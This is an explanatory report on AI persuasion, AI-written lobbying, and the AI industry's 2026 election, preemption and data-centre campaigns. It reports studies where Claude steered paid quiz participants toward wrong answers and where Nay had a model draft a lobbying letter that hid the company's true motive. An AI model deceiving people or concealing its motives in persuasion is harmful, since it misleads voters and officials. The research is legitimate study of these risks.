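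The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, the kind of persuasion that matters most for safety. They think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible, because much of what determines the result is unpredictable.

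Narayanan and Kapoor also explained why existing tests did not settle the matter. In some, people only had to report whether they believed a claim, which required no sacrifice. In another, people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity of their own accord. The same objections apply to most of the 2026 results. Agreeing with a policy proposal requires no sacrifice, and donating from a £1 bonus requires less than giving up £20.

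In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to quiz questions with two options, so following bad advice cost them money. A human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them by chat, sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes towards the wrong one. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. When the aim was to mislead, people chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human. Some would have answered wrongly anyway, so these figures overstate how often the persuaders misled people, but the difference of about ten points between Claude and the humans is a fair comparison.

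However, the quiz experiment compared Claude with ordinary online workers, not trained persuaders. The people misled about the facts also believed they were acting in their own interest when they chose wrong answers. If Narayanan and Kapoor meant that AI could not talk people into something they knew would hurt them, the quiz does not test that claim. Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on, apparently because people noticed that its advice was unreliable. This would be a bigger problem for an applicant who deals with the same agency for years than for a campaign that contacts each voter once.

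No experiment has yet combined trained human persuaders with serious stakes for the person being persuaded, so the strict form of the prediction is untested. The evidence still makes it less plausible, because AI has beaten trained persuaders when the stakes were low and untrained ones when following bad advice cost money.

The result for slowed AI partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. AI and debaters did equally well when they wrote at the same speed and length, as one would expect if people were already about as persuasive as the medium allows. But Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that human slowness matters in few real tasks, and it mattered a lot in text conversations. They might reply that their prediction applied especially to teams with simple automated tools, and a team of debaters with prepared replies might keep up. They also left open how much to allow for minor human limitations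 such as impatience.

Even if the prediction is correct, it would apply to few approval stages, because most approvers do not act against their own interest when they say yes. A councillor who approves a badly designed plant may live miles from it, and a regulator who accepts weak evidence for a drug does not have to take the drug. An applicant only has to convince them that approval is reasonable, which is much closer to the policy questions on which AI beat the debaters. The prediction matters more for people whose decisions mainly affect themselves, such as a patient considering a risky trial.

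### What changes when the listener is an official

None of these experiments tested officials deciding a case in their own field. The participants were mostly online volunteers with no responsibility for the outcome and little reason to study the proposals. A drug reviewer, by contrast, has months to review a file of data, colleagues who may disagree, and a legal standard to apply. She usually has to give written reasons, and she hears from parties other than the applicant.

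The experiments offer a few hints about how much expertise protects people from AI persuasion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Knowledge therefore helped a little, but even the better-informed participants were members of the public, who know far less than a specialist. In the experiment with the fictional situation, people were more inclined to follow the AI assistant than the expert it contradicted, but the researchers had chosen a subject nobody knew anything about. In a UK AI Security Institute test reported in August 2026, an AI agent pressured a software maintainer to accept a change, and he refused.

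Results may not carry over even between groups of ordinary people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence their decisions about public policy, money or health, and the researchers compared it with information cards, not with human persuaders. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and between countries. Its use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. Counting manipulative passages in an applicant's messages would therefore show an agency how the applicant had behaved, but not how much the messages had influenced anyone.

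Another difference is that the persuaders and participants in the conversation experiments were strangers, whereas officials often deal with the same company staff repeatedly, as FDA officials did with Biogen's staff before the agency approved aducanumab. An official who knows and trusts someone at the company may listen to that person more than to a chatbot that writes five times as much.

The experiments resemble some approval decisions more than others. A referendum voter has about as much information and responsibility as the participants had, and a campaign could reach her through the same kind of text conversation. An expert regulator differs from the participants in almost every way that might matter. A local councillor is in between, since she votes on technical questions without being a specialist and gets many of her arguments from the people who write to her.

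## Lobbying legislators with AI-written letters

Legislators can change the rules that regulators apply, and they learn what voters want partly from the letters and emails they receive. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether state legislators would mistake emails written by a language model for emails from real constituents.

### 32,398 emails to state legislators

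Kreps and Kriner chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote letters arguing for a left-wing or right-wing position on each. The researchers then gave GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, 12 letters as examples, one for each side of each issue. GPT-3 wrote 100 new letters for each side of each issue (Blackwood, 2023, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*).

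To avoid spam filters, the researchers first phoned about 30 legislative offices to ask how much email they received. They made up the senders' names by combining common first names and surnames from government lists, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). A program then sent each legislator about five emails, one every other day, in a random mix of student and AI writing. The Intermountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023) reports a total of 32,398 emails to 7,132 legislators. The researchers told the legislators about the deception afterwards.

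Legislators replied to 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, but GPT-3 still got about nine replies for every ten the students got.

The results varied by issue. In their own account for Brookings, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner report that letters by GPT-3 and by people had virtually identical reply rates on gun control and health care. GPT-3's reply rate was slightly higher on education, though this could be chance, and about four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

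Some legislators replied warmly. The AI wrote one letter as a 15-year-old girl called Margaret whose friend had had an abortion, and a legislator thanked Margaret by name for her support. In another letter, "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father. The legislator who received it agreed with its position on guns, asked whether the writer's name was really Rebecca, and suggested meeting in person.

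Legislators who had been suspicious told the researchers that the letters did not mention the district, or came from a name that nobody in a small district recognised. One legislator from a poorer district said his constituents "write like they talk", while the AI-written letters were formal, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. That article, by a former congressman, printed the openings of one student letter and one AI letter, but its labels are the reverse of those in Kreps and Kriner's own account.

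A campaign today could avoid most of these mistakes. Current models write much better than GPT-3, and a campaign with a voter list could use the names of people who live in the district and mention a local road or school. That would mean using real people's names without permission, as happened in the South Coast and Bay Area comment campaigns.

### From a reply to a vote

Kreps and Kriner measured replies because legislators have little time and are unlikely to answer messages that are obviously automated. A similar reply rate therefore suggests that most offices thought the AI's letters were about as genuine as the students'.

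Reply rates are a rough measure of whether a letter convinced an office. The legislator who wrote to Rebecca replied despite noticing something odd, so a reply does not show that the office was fully convinced. More than 80% of the students' letters got no reply, so silence does not mean that an office recognized a letter as AI-written. The students were also not constituents, and a real resident writing about her own street might have got more replies than either the students or GPT-3.

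A reply also does not mean that the letter changed the legislator's mind. A legislator's office can thank someone for writing, and the legislator can still vote the other way. Kreps and Kriner did not ask the legislators to vote on anything and collected no data on votes.

Other research suggests that genuine contact from constituents can affect votes. In a Michigan experiment published in 2015, the political scientists Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents contact a randomly chosen group of state legislators about a bill. Contact made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. If AI-written letters pass as real ones, they might have some of the same influence. But this inference combines two very different experiments, and legislators can check the identity of real voters who contact them.

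The former congressman writes in The New Republic that his briefing before a vote usually included a count of constituents' emails and calls. A fake letter could change that count even if no one read it closely.

### Finding the legislator who matters

Sending more letters is a crude way to use AI. In a January 2023 essay, republished on Schneier on Security as *AI and Political Lobbying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders described a more worrying use. They argued that an AI system could study how a legislature works, find the people with the most influence over a particular decision, and aim a campaign at them.

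Such a system might begin with public records of votes, committee seats, speeches and donations. While a bill was in committee, the system would look for undecided committee members. As a full-chamber vote approached, it would concentrate on the majority party. It might also identify members who have influence with the party's leaders but a low public profile, since fewer lobbyists compete for their attention. For each of these legislators, it could work out which interest group they listen to, how large a donation might influence that group, and what message to send to the group's members.

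Suppose a developer wants a law that automatically grants a permit if an agency does not answer within six months. A committee of 15 must approve it first. Six members support it, six oppose it and three are undecided, so the developer needs two of those three. Two well-prepared conversations could be enough, whereas sending thousands of letters to the whole legislature would be wasteful and might attract attention. The new deadline would then apply to every later project too.

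Schneier and Sanders point out that starting early is a large advantage, because public opinion and news coverage can settle quickly. Lobbying firms tend to work within one state, since laws and procedures differ so much between states. AI could make it practical for one firm to follow every state legislature at once and offer the same clause wherever a suitable bill appeared.

This kind of campaign would be harder to detect than a flood of comments because the AI might only advise a human lobbyist, who would then make an ordinary phone call. According to The Washington Times (2023), Schneier and Sanders have proposed using software to look for unusual lobbying spending around amendments and requiring lobbyists to disclose more of what they do in private. Either measure could reveal the campaign, even if no one could prove that AI had planned it.

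### Nay's test of an AI lobbyist

In the same month, Nay (2023) tested an early way to automate part of this work in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*. He gave an OpenAI model the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its business, then asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases.

The model's answers were only slightly useful. Most of the bills were irrelevant to the company, so always answering "no" would have been right 70.9% of the time. The model got about 20 more answers right than that strategy would have. But OpenAI's previous model had been right only 52.2% of the time, and Nay expected the improvement to continue.

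When the model classified a bill as relevant, it also drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor. One letter, for the drug company Alkermes, concerned a bill that would let the government negotiate drug prices. The first draft supported the negotiations, which a drug company would probably oppose. Nay then added to the instructions that the company wanted to maximise its profits and avoid regulation, and that the letter should give broader reasons for changes to the bill instead of the real ones. The second draft praised the bill's goal but asked the government to consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing in the negotiations.

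Nay gave the instruction to hide the motive, and a client could give a human lobbyist the same instruction. A hidden motive does not make an argument false, and a legislator can assume that a drug company is thinking of its profits. The deception would be more serious if the letter appeared to come from a patient. Nay did not send the letters to legislators, so the test did not measure their effect.

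### What lobbyists and campaigns do with AI now

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, an association for lobbyists described its use of such tools as "getting our feet wet", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*. By 2026 some firms were selling AI tools to clients. FTP (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, announced a service that sorts each day's bills, hearings and news by the client's interests, a commercial version of Nay's first task. A second service tests messages on "synthetic audiences", computer models meant to respond as particular groups would. FTP says these tools help its human lobbyists, but its announcement gives no results to show whether they win votes.

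Political consultants, who mostly work on election campaigns, have also adopted AI quickly. In a March 2026 survey of 213 consultants, 83% said they used it for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Use Among Political Consultants is Booming. Here’s How*. About a third called it very effective. The effectiveness rating is the consultants' opinion of their own tools, and "use" could mean anything from correcting an email to planning a campaign.

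Some election campaigns let AI talk to voters directly. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that a person usually writes the first text message and the AI takes over when someone answers. Vector Political, one of the firms selling this service, says it sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per hundred messages, far below the 10% of a town's adults in the earlier example. The software also records what each voter cares about. A lobbyist could use these records to tell a legislator which of her voters might object to a project, and why.

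There is much less evidence of AI agents lobbying legislators on their own. Kreps said in 2023 that she knew of no malicious use of fake constituent emails, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*. In the spring of 2026, lawmakers in New York received emails in the names of people who had not sent them, but nobody has documented that AI was involved.

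Those emails supported the governor's plan to lower car insurance premiums by limiting what some crash victims could claim. They came through Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group funded by the ride-hailing company Uber, which had spent more than $8 million on the campaign. One email was in the name of a man who had died in 2015. Streetsblog's *Talk About Insurance Fraud!*, which criticizes the plan, reports that several lawmakers received between 300 and 5,000 emails each. The group blamed "technical anomalies".

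### What lobbying buys

Letters are only a small part of lobbying. A lobbyist may also get meetings, supply information, help draft laws, and remind legislators of who might help or hurt them at the next election.

Donations can make meetings easier to get. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All the members had donated to political campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this only to a randomly chosen group of offices. Senior policymakers in that group were available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. The experiment did not measure what the meetings achieved.

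Personal connections are also worth money. In 2012 the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen reported that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy and could write just as well, so clients had apparently been paying partly for access to the senator.

Information and help with drafting matter because legislators have small staffs and vote on many subjects. A lobbyist who explains how a bill would affect a factory, or supplies the text of an amendment, does work the legislator's office might not otherwise do. A 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found at least 10,000 bills in eight years that state legislators had copied almost entirely from model texts, many written by industry or interest groups.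 More than 2,100 became law. Many of the sponsors probably agreed with the policy already, so the text saved them time but didn't need to persuade them.

Even well-funded lobbying often fails. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for a book published in 2009 and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Wealthy groups often had wealthy opponents, and whoever defended the existing law had an advantage. A developer who wants a faster approval process lacks that advantage, because the developer has to change the law.

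| What lobbying provides | What AI makes cheaper | What AI does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Finding the right person and preparing for the meeting | A relationship, or a reason to grant the meeting |
| Information | Research, summaries and answers to objections | Trust that the information is accurate |
| Drafting help | Amendments suited to each state's law | A legislator willing to sponsor them |
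| Electoral promises and threats | Identifying and contacting interested voters | Money and actual votes |

AI helps with the tasks in the middle column but does not supply what is in the right-hand column, so it could make lobbying cheaper without making it much more successful. These limits may change, since an AI system that gave a legislator's office accurate advice for several years might earn some trust. But it would still need a client to provide donations, and a legislator who doubted a threat to her seat could ask how many of her voters were behind it.

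Spending figures do not yet suggest that AI is replacing human lobbying. Total lobbying spending in the United States was about $5.3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government (2026). AI companies are also spending more on lobbying. Anthropic reported $3.53 million for the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Cheaper research could even increase spending on lobbyists if it made each meeting more productive.

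### If officials stop trusting letters

AI-written letters may not have much influence for long. Writing a letter takes effort, so a legislator can infer that people who write probably care about the issue. If software can produce the same letter in a second, the legislator has less reason to draw that conclusion. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to become more sceptical, and advise them to give less weight to the volume of mail.

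Some legislators' offices have started to disregard mass-produced messages. In Britain, the office of one Labour member of parliament (MP) has stopped answering campaigns that let people send a ready-made letter with a click, so that staff can concentrate on individual letters, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. In New York, one legislator's staff checked some of the names on suspicious faxes against the voter register, found none of them, and eventually unplugged the fax machine. Another lawmaker told Streetsblog that emails about insurance were no different from "all the other robotrash we get".

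The British office's rule works against form letters, but AI can write a different letter for every supporter. Those letters would look like individual correspondence and might get an answer, while residents who openly used a form letter would not. Offices can't ignore everything written with AI either. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* reports that a caseworker for another Labour MP told the Guardian that about half the emails her office receives are AI-generated to some extent. Many of these presumably come from constituents with real problems who wanted help with the wording.

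*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes between AI agents sending a public body more requests and sending it more complex ones. A limit on how many messages someone can send does little about complexity. If an office receives the same number of letters but each is three times as long, it still needs more time to read them.

Giving every letter less weight also does not correct a misleading count. Suppose 100 residents write against a project and 20 write in favour, and a campaign adds 480 convincing fakes in favour. The legislator sees 500 letters for the project and 100 against. If she counts each letter as a tenth, the totals become 50 and 10, and support still appears to be five times the opposition. She can avoid this error by ignoring the count, but then she won't learn that the real letters were five to one against the project.

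The legislator would have to learn what people want another way. Kreps and Kriner suggest opinion polls in the district and more frequent town meetings. Kreps is fairly optimistic, and argues that the move from paper letters to email was a bigger change than the move from email templates to GPT-3. Legislators adapted to email and may also adapt to AI-written letters.

The adaptation could still favour people who already have influence. Private conversations with the legislator matter more when letters carry less weight, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors get such conversations more easily. If the office stops reading its mail, a tenant who can only write letters loses her main way of being heard, while a company with a lobbyist is barely affected. Town meetings and open office hours would help, since anyone can attend for free, but a legislator with hundreds of thousands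 of constituents can meet only a few of them.

Nay raises the possibility that AI could also help people who cannot afford a lobbyist, as do Schneier and Sanders. A residents' association that would once have needed a lawyer could use a chatbot to find the committee that controls a planning bill, understand an amendment and write a competent reply. But Schneier and Sanders expect powerful institutions to gain the most, because they can combine the same tools with insiders and money. The association might learn which committee members are undecided, but it would still have to persuade one of them to meet.

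## The AI industry's campaigns for data centres and lighter rules

AI companies and their investors need permission to build data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, and they want legislators to regulate AI lightly. They spent heavily on both aims in 2025 and 2026. In November 2026 Americans elected a new Congress and voted on dozens of local data-centre measures, so there are official results to compare with the spending.

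### Who paid for the election campaigns

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override stricter state laws. Its lead committee raised $75.1 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker of official filings. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million of that, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million.

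A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and says it spent more than $63 million. Its main backer is Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Some critics suspect that Anthropic favours rules that would help its own business, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Money from the AI industry therefore paid for much of the campaigning on both sides.

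Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Citation Needed's tracker shows a lower total of $37.3 million, probably because it counts only independent expenditures, which are payments for advertisements and other appeals for or against a named candidate.

Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million, far more than its lead committee's filings show. The committee had $51.1 million left at the end of March 2026, according to a filing published by the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026). Meta had put $65 million into two committees that were still dormant in June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker.

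Unspent money can still influence a legislator who fears that a political committee will spend it against her. A critic of the industry quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* says Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation altogether. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that a group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks planned to score legislators on their support for President Trump's AI agenda before deciding whom to help. If such threats kept legislators from introducing bills, election results wouldn't show it.

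### What the money achieved

| Race | Main AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th House district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future: over $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won, but came out in favour of state AI rules |
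| North Carolina, House, Democratic primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| Montana, 1st House district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint. Guardrails Alliance, which is critical of AI: over $1 million against him | Flint lost |

Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. His defeat in June was Leading the Future's best-known success, but it is weak evidence that money decides elections, because his side spent almost twice as much as the other. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an obvious ally.

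The victory also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These rates are a poor measure of persuasion, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win anyway. Sledge found that, by late October, contested general-election races had received only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending.

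White's *Election results* counts money from the AI and cryptocurrency industries together. Their committees got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. But only 72% of the money went to the winning side, so the committees did worse in the contests where they spent more, which is where the spending should have had the most effect if it worked.

Graham's defeat looks like a clearer failure. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 and that Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". But Republicans lost across much of the country, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party. One race cannot show whether the advertisements narrowed Graham's loss or the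 money helped Andrews.

The committees also did little to persuade voters about AI. Both networks' advertisements in the early primaries mostly left it out and discussed immigration, Trump or health care, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*. The committees wanted to choose the legislators who would later decide on AI rules, or to win their goodwill, but that doesn't guarantee their votes. Donalds disagreed with Leading the Future on state rules, and Ben McAdams of Utah, who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails.

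Filings list what a committee bought but not who wrote its messages. One payment listed in Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* covered "media placement / p2p text messaging", meaning texts sent to voters individually. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. This can make it harder to see who did the work. AI may have written some of the messages, since firms were selling automated texting to other campaigns that year. But neither these filings nor the reports by Sledge, Stan and NDTV Profit document AI doing any of the persuading, so the results are evidence only about paid persuasion.

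### The attempts to override state AI laws

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an industry group. Fighting bills one at a time is expensive, so a federal law that overrode many state AI laws would be valuable to AI companies.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
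| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress try again | Failed |
| December 2025 | An executive order creates a federal task force to sue states and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | Did not itself cancel any state law |
| March 2026 | The White House proposes a national standard | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | A House draft would override state laws for three years | 203 state legislators signed a letter against it |
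| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, proposes a statement that some state laws give way to federal rules | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding certain duties for developers of the largest models | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

Two attempts to preempt state AI laws failed in 2025, which NOTUS attributes to opposition from both parties. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) covers the second attempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the later steps.

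The 99 to 1 vote took place a month before Leading the Future began, so it was not a defeat for that network. But more than a year of campaigning since then has not produced a statute. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that industry and state representatives were still arguing in early December 2026 over whether Congress should override state laws.

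The new Congress will probably make a broad override of state rules harder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman cited this threshold as an obstacle to regulation, but it is equally an obstacle to the override his network wants. The industry needs only 41 senators to block a new federal rule, but 60 to remove existing state rules. Friendly legislators in safe seats are therefore more useful for preventing new approval stages than for abolishing existing ones.

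The industry has had mixed results in the states. The trade group CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing and then asked for a veto, but the governor signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also argues that a federal override would save the government about $600 billion by 2035, an estimate that depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

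A Utah bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, won a seat in that senate the same year after beating the sitting member in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce it.

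Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the change removed important safety and testing requirements. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department had sued over the old law, but no court had ruled on it. The new law gave the industry much of what it might have hoped to win in court, although the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the change.

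These accounts attribute the letters, testimony and economic estimates to named people and organisations. They don't document AI persuading anyone, though an office may well have used a model to draft a letter. Even so, the White House's letter to Utah presumably carried weight because of who sent it, especially after the executive order had threatened states' broadband money.

### How a data centre wins approval

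A data-centre developer in the United States usually needs several approvals. If zoning rules don't allow a data centre on the site, a city council or county board has to change them or grant an exception, normally after a public hearing. The electricity company or grid operator must agree to connect the building, after studying whether the network can carry the extra load. A large site may also need permits for its water use and backup generators. In some places, residents can force a vote on limiting data centres by collecting enough signatures.

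Different approvers look at different things. A grid engineer wants to know how much power the site will draw on a hot afternoon, while a neighbour may care about noise and her electricity bill. Advertising may win over the neighbour, but it doesn't add capacity to the power lines.

Companies have tried to win support for data centres with advertising and better terms. The New York Times reported that Meta spent $6.4 million in the last two months of 2025 on television advertisements presenting a data centre as good for a small town. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres and to stop asking for local property-tax reductions. The Trump administration also persuaded technology companies to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge", promising to pay their own way, according to *AI data centers comprehensively defeated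 at US midterm elections* in Tom's Hardware.

A promise to pay for electricity addresses a real objection, so it is a good reason for a resident to change her mind. The promise is worth more if she can enforce it. A council can write the terms into an agreement with the developer before approving the project, but a national pledge gives a town much less protection.

### Forty defeats in 41 local votes

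On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose tighter limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for some industrial projects. Over the whole year, 46 of 47 decided measures favoured greater limits, according to Ballotpedia's count in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026). Across the November measures, 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

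Some headlines exaggerated what the measures do. The text of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that at least six places voted for outright bans. Many other measures apply only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electricity demand, or last only a limited time, such as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

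The places that voted were not a random sample of American towns. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so opponents in those places were already organised. A town that welcomed its data centre would have had little reason to hold a vote. The results show that developers lose badly once local opposition is strong enough to reach the ballot, but they don't show how often developers would lose elsewhere.

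Developers do not seem to have lost for lack of money. Mother Jones cites a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in reporting a high ratio, and the article does not break the figure down by town. If the ratio is roughly right, heavy spending won developers very few victories.

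No account of these votes in Mother Jones, Tom's Hardware or National Law Review documents AI writing or delivering the companies' messages, so the votes don't test the AI persuaders that beat debaters in experiments. But the experiments allow a rough estimate of how many opponents an AI campaign would have had to reach. To turn a 77% vote for limits into a tie, a developer would have to convert 27 of every 77 opponents, or 35%. In the experiments, AI converted 48% of initial opponents. At that rate, the developer would have to hold similar conversations with about 73% of its opponents, and do so shortly before the vote because the effect fades. Many opponents would refuse to talk to a developer's chatbot, and people probably hold firmer views about a building near their home than about the policies in the experiments.

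### How much the votes slow construction

The local defeats have had a limited effect on construction so far. Local governments and voters have enacted more than 300 bans across the United States, but only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, have been delayed, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027.

An older estimate suggests much more disruption. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between late March and June 2025. Tom's Hardware counted delays that followed from bans, while Data Center Watch counted opposition more broadly, which can stop a project before anyone passes a ban. Neither figure shows what share of all applications officials approved or refused.

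New limits have little effect on current projects partly because state law often protects a developer's vested right to finish a project that already has its approvals, so the limits mainly affect later applicants. National Law Review adds that limits may even help the owners of approved sites, who will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. These owners have little reason to pay for a campaign that would make approval easier for rivals.

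Developers can also change their projects rather than persuade people to accept them. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because of local resistance. Some of these would fall below a 25-megawatt limit. A company that builds several small sites avoids the vote on a large one, although it still needs land, power and a connection for each.

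### What Americans think of AI and data centres

Americans were already wary of AI before most of these campaigns began. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

Views of data centres seem to have worsened since then. In a 2025 poll by the news outlet Heatmap, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. A Gallup poll released in May 2026 found that a majority had concerns about data-centre construction in their area. By August 2026, 75% opposed data-centre development in their community, according to a Heatmap poll reported by The New Republic. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because the wording may have changed between the two Heatmap polls.

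In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That probably overstates AI's influence, because people often say a subject matters when asked about it directly. Before the election, voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

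Opposition apparently grew in the months when the industry spent the most, while people were also hearing about rising electricity bills and AI-enabled hacking. This doesn't prove that the industry's campaigns had no effect, since opinion might have been even worse without them.

### Local costs and quiet influence

One explanation of the defeats is that persuasion fails when people can see the harm to themselves. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among voters' main concerns. An organiser in northern Florida told Mother Jones that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. People whose bills have risen have their own evidence, which an advertisement about jobs doesn't change.

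This explanation fits the local votes well, but it can't be complete. The exit poll shows that many people distrust AI in general, including people who live nowhere near a data centre. Senators of both parties voted against the ban on state laws, even though the ban would not have placed a data centre in any town. Visible local drawbacks seem to make existing distrust stronger and easier to organise around.

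The other explanation is that, despite its public losses, the industry wins where few people are watching, through influence that leaves less of a record than an election does. Utah's bill failed, Colorado weakened its law, and most data centres already under construction are going ahead.

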